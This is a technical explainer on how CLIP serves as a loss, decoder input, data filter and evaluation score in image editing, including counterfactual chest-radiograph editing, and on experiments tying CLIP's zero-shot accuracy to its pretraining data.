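Some image editing methods also depend on CLIP through its text encoder. Several medical image editing methods build on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator that uses this encoder to turn the user's prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 never computes a CLIP image embedding, so gaps in the image encoder cannot affect its pictures through this connection.

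### CLIP as a loss

The clearest example is VQGAN-CLIP (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which has been public since April 2021. It uses an existing image generator without changing its weights. The generator draws a picture from a list of numbers called a latent code, and editing starts from the code for the user's picture. CLIP embeds the current picture and the target text, and the distance between the two embeddings is the loss. The method calculates how a small change to each number in the code would alter the loss, adjusts the code to lower it, draws the new picture, and repeats this 400 times. Starting from a random code gives a new picture instead of an edit.

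StyleCLIP does much the same with a generator that specialises in one kind of picture, such as faces. Its "global" loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the edited picture $x'$ and the target text $t'$, where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}=1-\cos\big(E_I(x'),\,E_T(t')\big)$$

The CLIP loss can fall without the edit happening. *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021) reports that training the generator's weights on this loss can add pixel-level patterns that raise the similarity without producing the object in the text. The loss can also fall when the image changes in the wrong place. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "green lipstick", where the method may turn the hair green and get stuck there, because green hair also brings the picture closer to the text.

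StyleGAN-NADA's remedy was to compare changes. Besides the target text, the user supplies a text $t$ for the original picture $x$, for example "face" for the original and "angry face" for the target. The directional loss is one minus the cosine between the change in the image embedding and the change in the text embedding:

$$\Delta I=E_I(x')-E_I(x),\qquad \Delta T=E_T(t')-E_T(t),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dir}}=1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

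The fraction alone is the CLIP direction score, which ranges from −1 to 1. An edit that is perfect by this measure scores 1 and has a loss of 0.

StyleGAN-NADA trains one copy of the generator and keeps a frozen copy as a reference. The directional loss discourages the trained copy from collapsing onto a single output. If it drew the same picture every time, the directions from the different reference pictures to that picture would differ, and they could not all match $\Delta T$. *DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021) adds that this loss also makes it harder to find a pixel pattern that fools CLIP, because the pattern would have to differ from picture to picture.

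DiffusionCLIP applies the directional loss to a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step. It first runs this process backwards, turning the user's picture into noise from which the model can rebuild it almost exactly. It then fine-tunes the model with the directional loss until the same noise produces the edited picture. Fine-tuning takes one to seven minutes on one graphics card. Kim and colleagues add an identity loss because the directional loss alone does not protect the parts of the picture that should stay the same. The identity loss penalises pixel changes and, for faces, changes in who the person appears to be.

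Another problem is that cosine similarity ignores length, so doubling an edit's shift in CLIP space leaves the loss unchanged if the direction is right. The loss therefore doesn't limit the size of an edit, which Yu and colleagues blame for excessive edits. Their alternative loss rewards edits that match both the usual direction from source text to target text and the direction from the original picture to the target text. It penalises edits that move towards neutral descriptions of the original. They also embed randomly tilted views of the edited picture, because a pixel pattern that misleads CLIP in one view will seldom do so in all of them.

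### How the directional loss can reward the wrong edit

Suppose someone asks an editor to add a small pleural effusion, a collection of fluid around the lung, to a normal chest radiograph. A correct edit blurs the sharp corner at the base of the lung. An unwanted edit draws a drainage tube and leaves the lung as it was. Imagine again that embeddings have only two numbers, and that the change in the text embedding is $\Delta T=(1,0)$. With invented values for the image changes, the results are:

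| Edit | Change in image embedding | Direction score | Directional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| fluid only | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| tube only | (0.30, 0.05) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| fluid and tube | (0.32, 0.15) | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The correct edit has a length of $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.10^2}=0.102$ and a cosine of $0.02/0.102=0.196$. The unwanted edit has a length of 0.304 and a cosine of 0.986, so the optimiser moves towards the tube. Once the tube is there, adding the fluid as well raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09, assuming the two changes add linearly. The loss is therefore lower for a picture without the finding the user asked for.

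An identity loss may not help. It would have to be at least 0.79 higher for the tube than for the fluid to reverse the ranking of the first two rows. But a thin tube could easily change fewer pixels than a patch of fluid, and a penalty on pixel changes would then favour the tube even more.

In this example the image encoder does respond to the fluid. The embedding moves by 0.10, almost at right angles to the text direction, and a linear probe trained on enough labelled radiographs could detect that movement. An editor that relies on the text direction cannot detect it, for the same reason that zero-shot classification can fail where a probe succeeds. It would be worse if the encoder did not respond to the fluid at all, because $\Delta I$ would then reflect only the editor's other changes.

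In *Region-Aware Diffusion for Zero-shot Text-driven Image Editing*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried to change the coffee in a cup to water. The liquid became water, but they note that the cup may also turn into a glass, and they attribute this to the close association between the word "water" and transparent cups. In another example, coffee still falling into the cup did not turn into water.

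Huang and colleagues' image editor uses three CLIP models. One, with a small added network, finds the region to edit from a text such as "a dog". Another supplies the loss that pushes this region towards the new text, and a third scores the results. The team chose a different model for scoring to make the comparison fairer, but all three were trained on image-text pairs from the web, and probably all three associate water with glass. A score from any of them might well go up if an edit that asked for water also turned a cup to glass. The team also asked 70 people to choose between their results and those of other methods, which is a better check because people would notice that the cup had changed.

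### Decoding the embedding

A generator can also draw a picture directly from a CLIP embedding, as DALL·E 2 does, instead of adjusting a picture towards one. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) calls this design unCLIP and uses the term "decoder" for the part that turns the embedding into a picture. IP-Adapter (2023) does something similar with Stable Diffusion, passing the CLIP embedding of a reference picture to the generator alongside the text prompt.

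To edit an image, unCLIP represents it as a CLIP embedding and a noise pattern that holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild it. It subtracts the text embedding of the old description from that of the new one, rotates the image embedding a quarter to a half of the way towards the difference, and decodes the result with the same noise. The difference is the $\Delta T$ of the directional loss, applied in a single step without an optimiser. Details that exist only in the noise pattern can survive the edit, but the text cannot be used to change them.

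Decoding is also a good way to find out what an embedding contains. If the decoder generates several images from one embedding with different noise, only the features that stay the same come from the embedding. When Ramesh and colleagues did this with a surrealist painting, every variation kept a clock and the surreal style, but less essential details changed.

When reconstructing a picture of several objects with different properties, the decoder often swaps the colours of two objects or gets their relative sizes wrong. With the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", unCLIP did worse than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that works from the caption without a CLIP image embedding. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the embedding records the objects and the colours but doesn't explicitly link them. This fits how CLIP learns, since a training batch seldom contains the same two cubes with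 the colours swapped.

When prompted for a sign with the words "deep learning", unCLIP garbled the spelling. This is weaker evidence about the image embedding, because the pictures came from a text prompt and not from encoding a real sign. The embedding may not record spelling precisely, but Ramesh and colleagues also blame the way the system splits captions into chunks of letters, which hides how words are spelled. They attribute the poor detail in crowded scenes to the decoder, which generates images at 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges them.

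"Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents" describes an experiment in which an apple has a label with the word "iPod" stuck on it. CLIP's zero-shot classifier gives "iPod" a probability of 99.98 per cent and the correct apple variety 0.02 per cent. But the paper's decoder, which generates images from the same embedding, still produces apples and never an iPod. The embedding therefore contains information about the apple that is lost only when it is compared with the class names.

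With specialised images, a decoder can invent details, a risk that a classifier does not have. It is designed to produce a realistic picture, so it replaces anything missing from the embedding with a plausible guess. If the embedding of a tissue slide held only its colours and general texture, the decoder could return a clean slide with invented cells, and someone who had not seen the original would have no reason to doubt it.

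### CLIP as a filter on training pairs

InstructPix2Pix (2023) popularised editors that learn from examples, each made up of a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. Few people have millions of these examples, so other models generate most of them, and many are wrong.

*Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes how teams use CLIP to filter out bad examples. For instructions to remove an object, one check compares the edited picture with the text. Another compares the original and edited pictures, along with their pixels, to make sure that the rest of the scene is still there. A third tests whether the picture has changed in the direction that the instruction implies. For instructions to replace an object, CLIP similarity can confirm that the right substitute has appeared.

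Such a filter might discard correct edits of expert images and keep wrong ones. With the invented radiograph scores, a minimum direction score of 0.25 would discard the correct edit, which scores 0.20, and keep the incorrect edit that adds a tube, which scores 0.99. A minimum of 0.1 would keep both. An editing model trained on the remaining pairs would learn to draw tubes when asked for fluid, even if it contained no part of CLIP, and its users could not easily trace the error to the filter.

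### CLIP as a score

The directional loss formula also serves as a score for finished edits. *EditCLIP* (2025) and *FlowSlider* (2026) both report this score, and *EditCLIP* computes it with the original CLIP encoders. Evaluators usually pair it with a measure of how well the edit preserves the original picture. Neither score is enough alone, since returning the original picture unchanged, for example, gives perfect preservation.

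Yang, Hui and colleagues (2025) measured in *Complex-Edit* how well CLIP scores agree with human judgements of edited pictures. They used 800 pairs of pictures from two commercial editors, made from instructions that combined one to eight changes. At least two people judged which picture in each pair followed the instruction better and which preserved more of the original. They then correlated these choices with the difference between the two pictures' CLIP scores, and did the same with scores from GPT-4o, a multimodal language model that graded each picture against a written rubric.

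| What people compared | CLIP score | Correlation, CLIP | Correlation, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the picture follows the instruction | direction score | 0.182 | 0.468 |
| whether the rest of the picture is preserved | image similarity | 0.523 | 0.530 |

CLIP was about as good as GPT-4o at judging preservation, but much worse at judging whether the requested change had happened. Even GPT-4o's agreement with people was only moderate. The comparison somewhat disadvantages CLIP, because a single direction in embedding space has to represent up to eight changes at once, while GPT-4o's grade was averaged over 40 attempts per picture. But these were everyday pictures, the kind CLIP handles best, so there is little reason to expect the direction score to do better on radiographs.

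Two recent papers supplement CLIP scores with multimodal models as judges. *MADI* (2025) lists weaknesses of the direction score, including its dependence on CLIP's own embedding space and its failure to measure perceptual quality, and adds Gemini Flash as a judge. *SIA* (November 2026), a benchmark in which an editor copies a demonstrated change onto a new picture, uses three multimodal models as judges. It still reports two CLIP scores because, it says, they do not depend on a judge. Nobody has to choose a judge or write a rubric for these scores, but they still come from a trained model with gaps of its own. *SIA* also found that the usual CLIP score for this task, which compares the output's change with the demonstrated change, penalises correct results when only part of the demonstration should carry over.

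### Which editors of 2025 and 2026 still use CLIP

Most methods that optimise a picture against a CLIP loss date from 2021–2023. Zang and colleagues still list the CLIP loss among the field's tools, but recent editors tend to learn from examples and use models other than CLIP to process instructions. *VINCIE* (2025) encodes instructions with a text encoder such as T5, which was trained only on text, and encodes pictures with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture so that a decoder can rebuild its pixels. *VIBE* (2026) interprets instructions with Qwen3-VL, a small multimodal language model. *VibeEdit* (October 2026) lets users draw their instructions on the picture. A frozen Qwen2.5-VL model interprets the marked-up picture, and an autoencoder encodes the original.

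*VIBE* gives a practical reason to move beyond the text-only modules, such as CLIP's text encoder or T5, through which many widely used generators take their instructions. An editing instruction often makes sense only together with the picture. For example, a text encoder alone cannot determine which object "Make the one on the left smaller" refers to.

These are research systems, and commercial editors may work differently. Replacing CLIP with a multimodal language model also does not guarantee better handling of specialised images, because the language model needs an image encoder too, often one trained in a similar way on image-text pairs from the web. The autoencoder is less of a concern because it is trained to reconstruct images, regardless of their meaning.

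General-purpose image editing now uses CLIP mainly for scoring, for filtering training data, and as the text encoder in older generators. This last use is still common in medical editing.

### Editing chest radiographs

Medical researchers edit images to answer "what if" questions. A counterfactual radiograph shows how the same patient's image would look with one thing changed, such as an enlarged heart returned to normal size. Such images can reveal what a diagnostic classifier relies on and fill gaps in its training data.

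In *PRISM*, for example, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CheXpert, a public collection of more than 200,000 chest radiographs. CheXpert has yes-or-no labels for diseases and medical devices, so they turned the labels into captions such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). They trained only the denoising network and kept the autoencoder and CLIP's text encoder frozen.

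A frozen general text encoder can still work here because the denoising network only needs different captions to produce different numbers, and it can learn from the radiographs what each set of numbers should look like in an image. Kumar and colleagues' results give some evidence that it did. When they added PRISM's edited images to a classifier's training data, its accuracy on held-out real radiographs rose from 80 to 88 per cent for pleural effusion and from 87 to 90 per cent for an enlarged heart.

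Kumar and colleagues probably use CLIP's image embeddings to check the quality of finished edits. They compute the direction score for each edit and discard edits that score below 0.1. They do not name the image encoder behind the score, but it is almost certainly CLIP's own, because its embeddings must match the text encoder's. The formula for the score uses the symbol $E_I$, which a diagram of the system uses for the autoencoder's image encoder. But the autoencoder turns a 512 by 512 image into 16,384 numbers, and the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion's CLIP model have 768, so a cosine cannot compare them. Since they mention no medical version of CLIP, the score most likely uses general CLIP.

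If so, the check cannot certify that a finding has appeared or gone. Write the change in the image embedding as the sum of two parts, $d$ from the finding and $n$ from everything else that the editor altered, such as the contrast or a tube:

$$\text{score}=\cos(d+n,\;\Delta T)$$

If the encoder does not capture the finding, $d$ is close to zero and the score is $\cos(n,\Delta T)$. Two edits that differ only in whether the effusion is still there then get the same score, so the filter must keep both or discard both. For example, if a slight change in contrast gives $n=(0.03,0.04)$ and the text direction is again $(1,0)$, the score is 0.6, six times the minimum, whether or not the effusion is still there. As with classifiers, changing the threshold cannot recover information that the embedding lacks.

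The filter can remove edits that went badly wrong. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a change unrelated to the text would rarely reach 0.1. The filter is much less likely to remove an edit that changed something associated with the disease instead of the disease itself, which is the typical error in medical images.

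### Other ways to judge a medical edit

Kumar and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the prediction of a classifier trained on radiographs, rather than relying on the direction score. For removing medical devices, the average shift was 0.845 for PRISM and 0.781 for an older method, but the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different classifiers. The classifier they trained on the original data also kept detecting devices in images from which PRISM had removed them, probably because devices and pleural effusion tend to occur together in that data.

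*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its own chest radiograph editor, InstructX2X, with three specialised models. One checks for the disease, and the other two estimate the patient's race and age, which an edit should not change. Each score below has a maximum of 100.

| Images | Disease | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
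| real follow-up radiographs | 84.7 | 99.6 | 88.8 |
| RoentGen | 84.5 | 53.2 | 18.6 |
| BiomedJourney | 81.3 | 79.1 | 64.4 |
| InstructX2X | 83.3 | 97.7 | 82.8 |

RoentGen scores almost as well as the real images on disease alone, but it is by far the worst at keeping the patient the same because it generates a new radiograph from the report without using the old one. A single score for whether the requested finding is present would not show this weakness. InstructX2X also takes its instructions through a frozen CLIP text encoder, so its results are further evidence that this part of CLIP does not prevent precise edits.

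Some medical papers still report CLIP scores. *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports a CLIP-I score of 0.870 for its editor and 0.868 for BiomedJourney. CLIP-I is usually the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of two images, but the paper does not name the encoder. A difference of 0.002 would mean little even with a good encoder, and if the encoder gives most chest radiographs similar embeddings, a high score does not show that an edit kept the patient's anatomy.

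### Two blinded readers

The most direct way to judge an edit is to have people look at it. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, October 2026) reports doing this for 240 requests, each to add or remove one of six findings in a radiograph.

The editor runs two copies of the denoising process, one towards the original image and one towards the edited image. A learned map, the gate, sets how much to take from each copy at each step and each place. At the end, a mask made from the gate maps copies the original pixels back wherever the image should not have changed. The editor was compared with a version trained with this final copying step, called composition, but without the gate, and with RadEdit, a 2024 editor that uses masks of the areas to change and to keep.

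Two readers checked every output without knowing which method had made it. A valid edit had to contain the requested change, leave other findings unchanged and have no serious flaws in structure or quality. Disagreements were resolved into a single verdict. In the table, κ measures how well the readers agreed before that, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Requested change made (%) | Unintended change (%) | Acceptable quality (%) | Valid edit (%) | κ |
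|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full editor | 96.7 | 1.7 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 0.82 |
| composition only | 95.8 | 2.1 | 97.9 | 91.7 | 0.80 |
| RadEdit | 92.1 | 7.1 | 97.1 | 82.1 | 0.75 |

Out of 240 requests, the full editor produced 224 valid edits, the version without the gate produced 220, and RadEdit produced 197. A difference of four edits is too small to show that the gate helps. On a larger set of 2,400 requests, the full editor beat the version without the gate by 1.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 2.8), but Afaq and Raza judged those edits themselves, using their own rubric, without the blinded readers. The full editor's lead over RadEdit was large in both tests.

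PRISM was not in the reader study, but it was in the larger one. It made the requested change in 93.2 per cent of cases, slightly more often than RadEdit. Only 78.3 per cent of its edits were valid overall, partly because 9 per cent contained an unintended change, the highest rate of any method. A minimum direction score is poorly suited to catching such edits, because they do contain the requested change, and the unintended one may even shift the image embedding in the same direction. These results may understate PRISM's performance, because Kumar and colleagues trained it on CheXpert images and the test radiographs came from a different collection, MIMIC.

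Afaq and Raza do not describe the qualifications of the readers in their study, and they say that the assessment covers task completion and visual plausibility, which do not establish clinical correctness. All the images came from one collection. They did not compute a CLIP direction score for the same 240 requests, so the study cannot show how often the score would have differed from the readers' judgments.

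### How much of this is CLIP's fault?

Few of these studies can attribute a failure to the encoder, because other parts of an editor also perform poorly on unfamiliar images. Kim and colleagues show this for the generators that StyleCLIP and similar methods use. Before CLIP can influence the edit, these methods have to find a latent code that reproduces the photograph, and this step often fails for poses or details that were rare in the generator's training data. In the paper's examples, the reconstruction of one face lost the hand on its cheek, and reconstructed churches had different architecture.

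The best-documented error in PRISM also comes from its training images rather than from the image encoder in its final check. When asked to remove an enlarged heart, PRISM removes the patient's pacemaker as well, but it keeps the pacemaker when asked to remove a pleural effusion. Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, found the same behaviour in a similar model trained on MIMIC. The labels mention only "support devices", so the model must have learned from the images that pacemakers and enlarged hearts go together. The correlation is real, since doctors implant pacemakers in many patients with enlarged hearts, but the model applied it where it should not have. A better image encoder in the final check would at most have caught the result.

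Afaq and Raza's experiments show how much the results depend on parts unrelated to CLIP's image encoder. When they removed the final copying step, valid edits on the 2,400 requests fell from 93.5 to 86.9 per cent. When they removed the part of the training loss that rewards making the requested change, valid edits fell to 77.8 per cent, although the untouched areas matched the original slightly better. None of these medical studies measured the encoder's contribution in the same way, which would require replacing the CLIP model in a loss, filter or score with a specialised one while keeping the generator, data and readers the same.

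## Experiments that change or measure the training data

When CLIP does badly on tissue slides, its pretraining data are the most obvious explanation, but the loss, the size of the network or the difficulty of the slides could also be responsible. To test the data explanation, researchers either count what a pretraining set contains and compare the counts with later performance, or alter the set and train a new CLIP model on it. OpenAI has not released its training pairs, so almost all of this work uses LAION and other public sets. Most of it also concerns birds, cars and sketches of dogs, so judging how much applies to radiographs takes some care.

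### Counting concepts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets. They took class names from 17 classification sets, and nouns from the captions or prompts of two image-caption matching sets and eight image generation sets. They then counted how often each concept appeared in five public pretraining sets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models trained on those sets (10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators).

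An image-caption pair counts towards a concept only if the concept is in both the caption and the picture. For captions, a program reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" becomes "dog", and looks up which captions contain each concept. If a concept's name has several words, the caption must contain all of them, though not necessarily together. For pictures, RAM++, a network that tags images, takes a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and returns the probability that the concept is in the picture. Only probabilities above 0.7 count, which misses some true cases but lets in few false ones.

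The double check matters because many captions have nothing to do with their pictures. The caption and picture shared no concept in 5 per cent of LAION-400M pairs and 36 per cent of pairs from YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs. The team also checked 200 random pairs from each set by eye and got similar figures, 7 and 40.5 per cent. LAION probably has fewer mismatches because its makers had already discarded pairs that CLIP scored as poor matches.

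### The log-linear trend

Plotted against the logarithm of concept frequency, zero-shot accuracy forms roughly a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

Here $f$ is the concept frequency, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model. Each tenfold increase in $f$ adds $b$ points. Going from 10 pairs to 100 takes 90 more pairs, the next equal gain takes 900 more, and the one after that 9,000. The "exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this growth.

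The table gives average accuracy in per cent for concepts in each frequency range. All three CLIP models use a ViT-B/16 image encoder.

| Pretraining set | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

The second and last columns are three tenfold steps apart, so the CC-12M model gains about 10 points per step and the LAION model about 6.2. At the LAION model's rate, a gain of 20 points would take about 1,700 times as many pairs.

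The trend held for three ways of wording the prompts, for counts based only on captions or only on pictures, and for two variants of CLIP with extra terms in the loss. It also appeared in image generators, both in automatic scores and in a small study where six people judged Stable Diffusion portraits of 360 public figures. Existing human ratings of generated pictures were less consistent.

Accuracy depends on more than a concept's frequency in the training data, despite the word "determines" in the paper's subtitle. On concepts with 100 to 1,000 image-text pairs, the model trained on CC-3M is 27.5 per cent accurate and the one trained on LAION is 61.3 per cent accurate. LAION does better even though its concepts in this range are probably more obscure, since they appear about as many times among 400 million pairs as the CC-3M concepts do among 3 million. The rest of the data must therefore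 help a great deal with rare concepts. For a specialised domain, a small number of relevant pairs could be more useful inside a large general dataset than alone.

The first column is also odd. LAION models of three sizes scored 47 to 60 per cent on concepts with a count of zero in their training data. Some of this may be real generalisation, but some is surely miscounting. One evaluation class is named "707320", a code for a version of the Boeing 707, and few people would write that code in a caption. The count for red-necked grebes in LAION-400M was also zero, and it is hard to believe that 400 million web pictures include no captioned photograph of this water bird. Udandarao and colleagues leave zero-count concepts out of their main plots for this reason, and report that the trend remains when these concepts are included.

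### Is frequency the cause?

The trend compares different concepts, and the rare ones may also be harder to recognise. Few captions mention Cassin's finch, but the bird also looks a lot like other finches, so a model could do worse on it than on pizza even if it had seen equal numbers of both. Two control experiments test how much of the trend is due to frequency.

The first control deals with near-copies. A concept with many pairs is more likely to have a training picture that closely resembles a test picture, and this resemblance could explain the higher accuracy. Udandarao and colleagues started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and near-duplicates. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to a test set, trained a new CLIP on the remaining 150 million and counted the concepts again. Accuracy fell sharply, but the log-linear trend between concept frequency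 and accuracy remained. The paper's main text describes similarity to the test sets in general, while its appendix specifies only the ImageNet validation photographs. If the appendix is right, the control removed few near-copies of images in other test sets, such as aircraft photographs or satellite images.

The second control found the same trend in CLIP models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images with generated captions and a deliberately different mix of concepts. This is the better answer to the objection about difficulty, because a different mix can make some difficult concepts common. Web datasets can't provide that variety. Concept counts in the four real sets used for CLIP correlate with each other at 0.63 to 0.97, despite large differences in collection and cleaning, so a concept that is scarce in one web dataset will usually be scarce in another.

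Neither control adds image-text pairs for one concept while holding everything else fixed, so the slope is at best a rough guide to how much collecting more examples would help.

### Let It Wag!

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called Let It Wag!, which has 130,000 web photographs of 290 of the concepts with the lowest counts in LAION-400M, among them eggnog, the Tibetan mastiff and the Beechcraft 1900 aircraft. Half of these concepts have fewer than 98 matching pairs in that dataset. To limit overlap with pretraining data, the team searched only for pictures from after January 2023, and they checked the labels by hand. They ran 40 CLIP models on the test and on ImageNet.

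| Model | ImageNet (%) | Let It Wag! (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 63.3 | 33.5 | 29.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| LAION-2B, ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 16.6 |
| WebLI, SO400M | 83.4 | 67.3 | 16.1 |
| filtered DataComp, ViT-H/14 | 83.4 | 71.9 | 11.5 |

The paper describes the drop as up to 20 points, but its full results show many larger drops, including for both OpenAI models above. The largest is almost 37 points. The gap narrows for the strongest models. Among the large models, scores on Let It Wag! rose about 1.6 points for each extra point on ImageNet.

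It is unclear how much of the gap comes from rarity, because Let It Wag! includes many warblers, finches and aircraft variants that are hard for anyone to tell apart. Its pictures are also all ordinary photographs, so it tests unusual subjects in a familiar kind of image, not unfamiliar kinds of image such as fluorescence micrographs.

### Two ways of removing similar images

The large drop in the 50-million-picture control seems to contradict *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), which removed training pictures that resembled the test pictures and found that CLIP lost little performance. Udandarao and colleagues took their pruning method from that paper, but it contains two methods, which explains the apparent contradiction.

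Both measure how alike two pictures are by the cosine similarity of their CLIP image embeddings. Near-pruning sorts LAION-200M by similarity to the closest test picture and removes the 50, 100 or 150 million most similar pictures. Accuracy on the corresponding test set then falls much faster than when the same number are removed at random. Udandarao and colleagues used the version with 50 million pictures removed.

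The other method uses ImageNet's own training photographs as a yardstick. For each test picture $t$, it removes a training picture $x$ if

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet-Train}} s(t,z)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. Suppose that the ImageNet training photograph most similar to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.60 to it. The method then removes every LAION picture above 0.60 and keeps one at 0.59. After this, LAION has no picture closer to any test picture than ImageNet has. The researchers did this for six test sets that share ImageNet's classes, separately and together.

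| | Near-pruning | Pruning to ImageNet's level |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed | 50 to 150 million | 0.14 to 12.4 million |
| Share of the training set | 25 to 75% | 0.1 to 6% |
| Effect on matching tests | large loss | 0 to 6 points |

Removing 12.4 million images, the largest cut of the second kind, lowered accuracy from 50.2 to 44.1 per cent on sketches and from 72.9 to 67.9 per cent on a mixed set of drawings, paintings and other depictions. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell by 0.6 points. By comparison, Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect a model trained only on ImageNet, with similar accuracy on photographs, to get about 14 per cent on the sketches.

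The two results are consistent. Near-copies of the test pictures explain only a small part of CLIP's accuracy, and pictures that are merely related explain much more. Near-pruning removes a quarter of the dataset, including many of these related pictures, while pruning to ImageNet's level of similarity leaves them in. After the cut for sketches, LAION still had 8.9 million pictures just below the similarity limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet.

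A similar experiment on radiographs would use CLIP itself to measure similarity between images. If CLIP gives most radiographs similar embeddings, it can't reliably identify the training image that most resembles a given one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked their similarities against a larger CLIP model and found good agreement, but that model's training data also came from LAION.

The same paper also reports that removing the pictures least like the tests barely lowered accuracy. A set of 100 million pictures chosen for similarity to the six tests gave an average accuracy of 50.7 per cent on them, against 51.1 per cent for all of LAION-400M. But on two sets of digits, one handwritten and one from house numbers, removing pictures unlike ImageNet lowered accuracy in several cases, and removing pictures like ImageNet raised it. A data team that judges its filters by everyday photographs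 could therefore throw out pictures that an unusual domain needs, and its benchmarks would not reveal the loss. These results are for digits, not tissue slides, but the mechanism would be the same.

The paper left out two less ordinary datasets, one from wildlife cameras and one of satellite images, partly because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on them was already so low, at 7.5 and 13.0 per cent.

### Training without drawings and paintings

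Removing sketches that look like the test sketches from the training data still leaves all the other sketches. In 2024, some of the same researchers tried to remove a whole kind of image (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures as natural (photographs or similar images with fine texture), renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and the like) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on part of these labels and applied them to LAION-200M, with a threshold strict enough that about 98 per cent of the selected pictures belonged to the right group. This gave them 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions.

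The classifiers also found renditions that the 2023 pruning had missed. These made up at least 6.4 per cent of the pictures, or more than 10 million, in the most heavily pruned of the sets matched to ImageNet's level.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of equal size with and without renditions. They tested each model on photographs and on renditions, after removing test pictures of the wrong kind. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

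| Training set, 57 million pairs | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. On most rendition tests, the natural-only model stayed at about 0.4 times the accuracy of the random-sample model as the training sets grew from 4 to 57 million pairs, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing renditions.

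This experiment is the clearest evidence that CLIP handles a kind of image mainly because it has seen that kind of image. Unlike the concept count, it changed the training data, and it kept the size of the data and the model the same. The model trained only on natural images still scored 17.8 per cent, which is far above chance because the tests have many classes, so photographs do teach CLIP something about drawings.

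Encouragingly, the random sample, which had roughly 5 to 8 million clear renditions, did nearly as well on renditions as the set with 13 million, though it also contained many ambiguous pictures that may have helped. In another experiment, the more natural pictures a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same contamination problem in other domains, but they didn't test any.

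### Varying styles and classes separately

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) built training sets to test, for example, whether CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog after seeing photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats. They started with captioned photographs and added pictures from DomainNet, which depicts the same classes of object in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles. Keeping the number of training pictures roughly constant, they divided the classes into two groups and always tested on the second, varying the style between tests.

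For sketches, accuracy on the second group of classes was:

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| photographs only | 19.5 |
| photographs and the other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| photographs and sketches of the first group | 19.2 |
| photographs, the other styles and sketches of the first group | 28.1 |
| photographs and sketches of unrelated objects | 27.1 |
| photographs, the other styles and sketches of unrelated objects | 36.9 |
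| photographs, all styles and sketches of the second group too | 44.3 |

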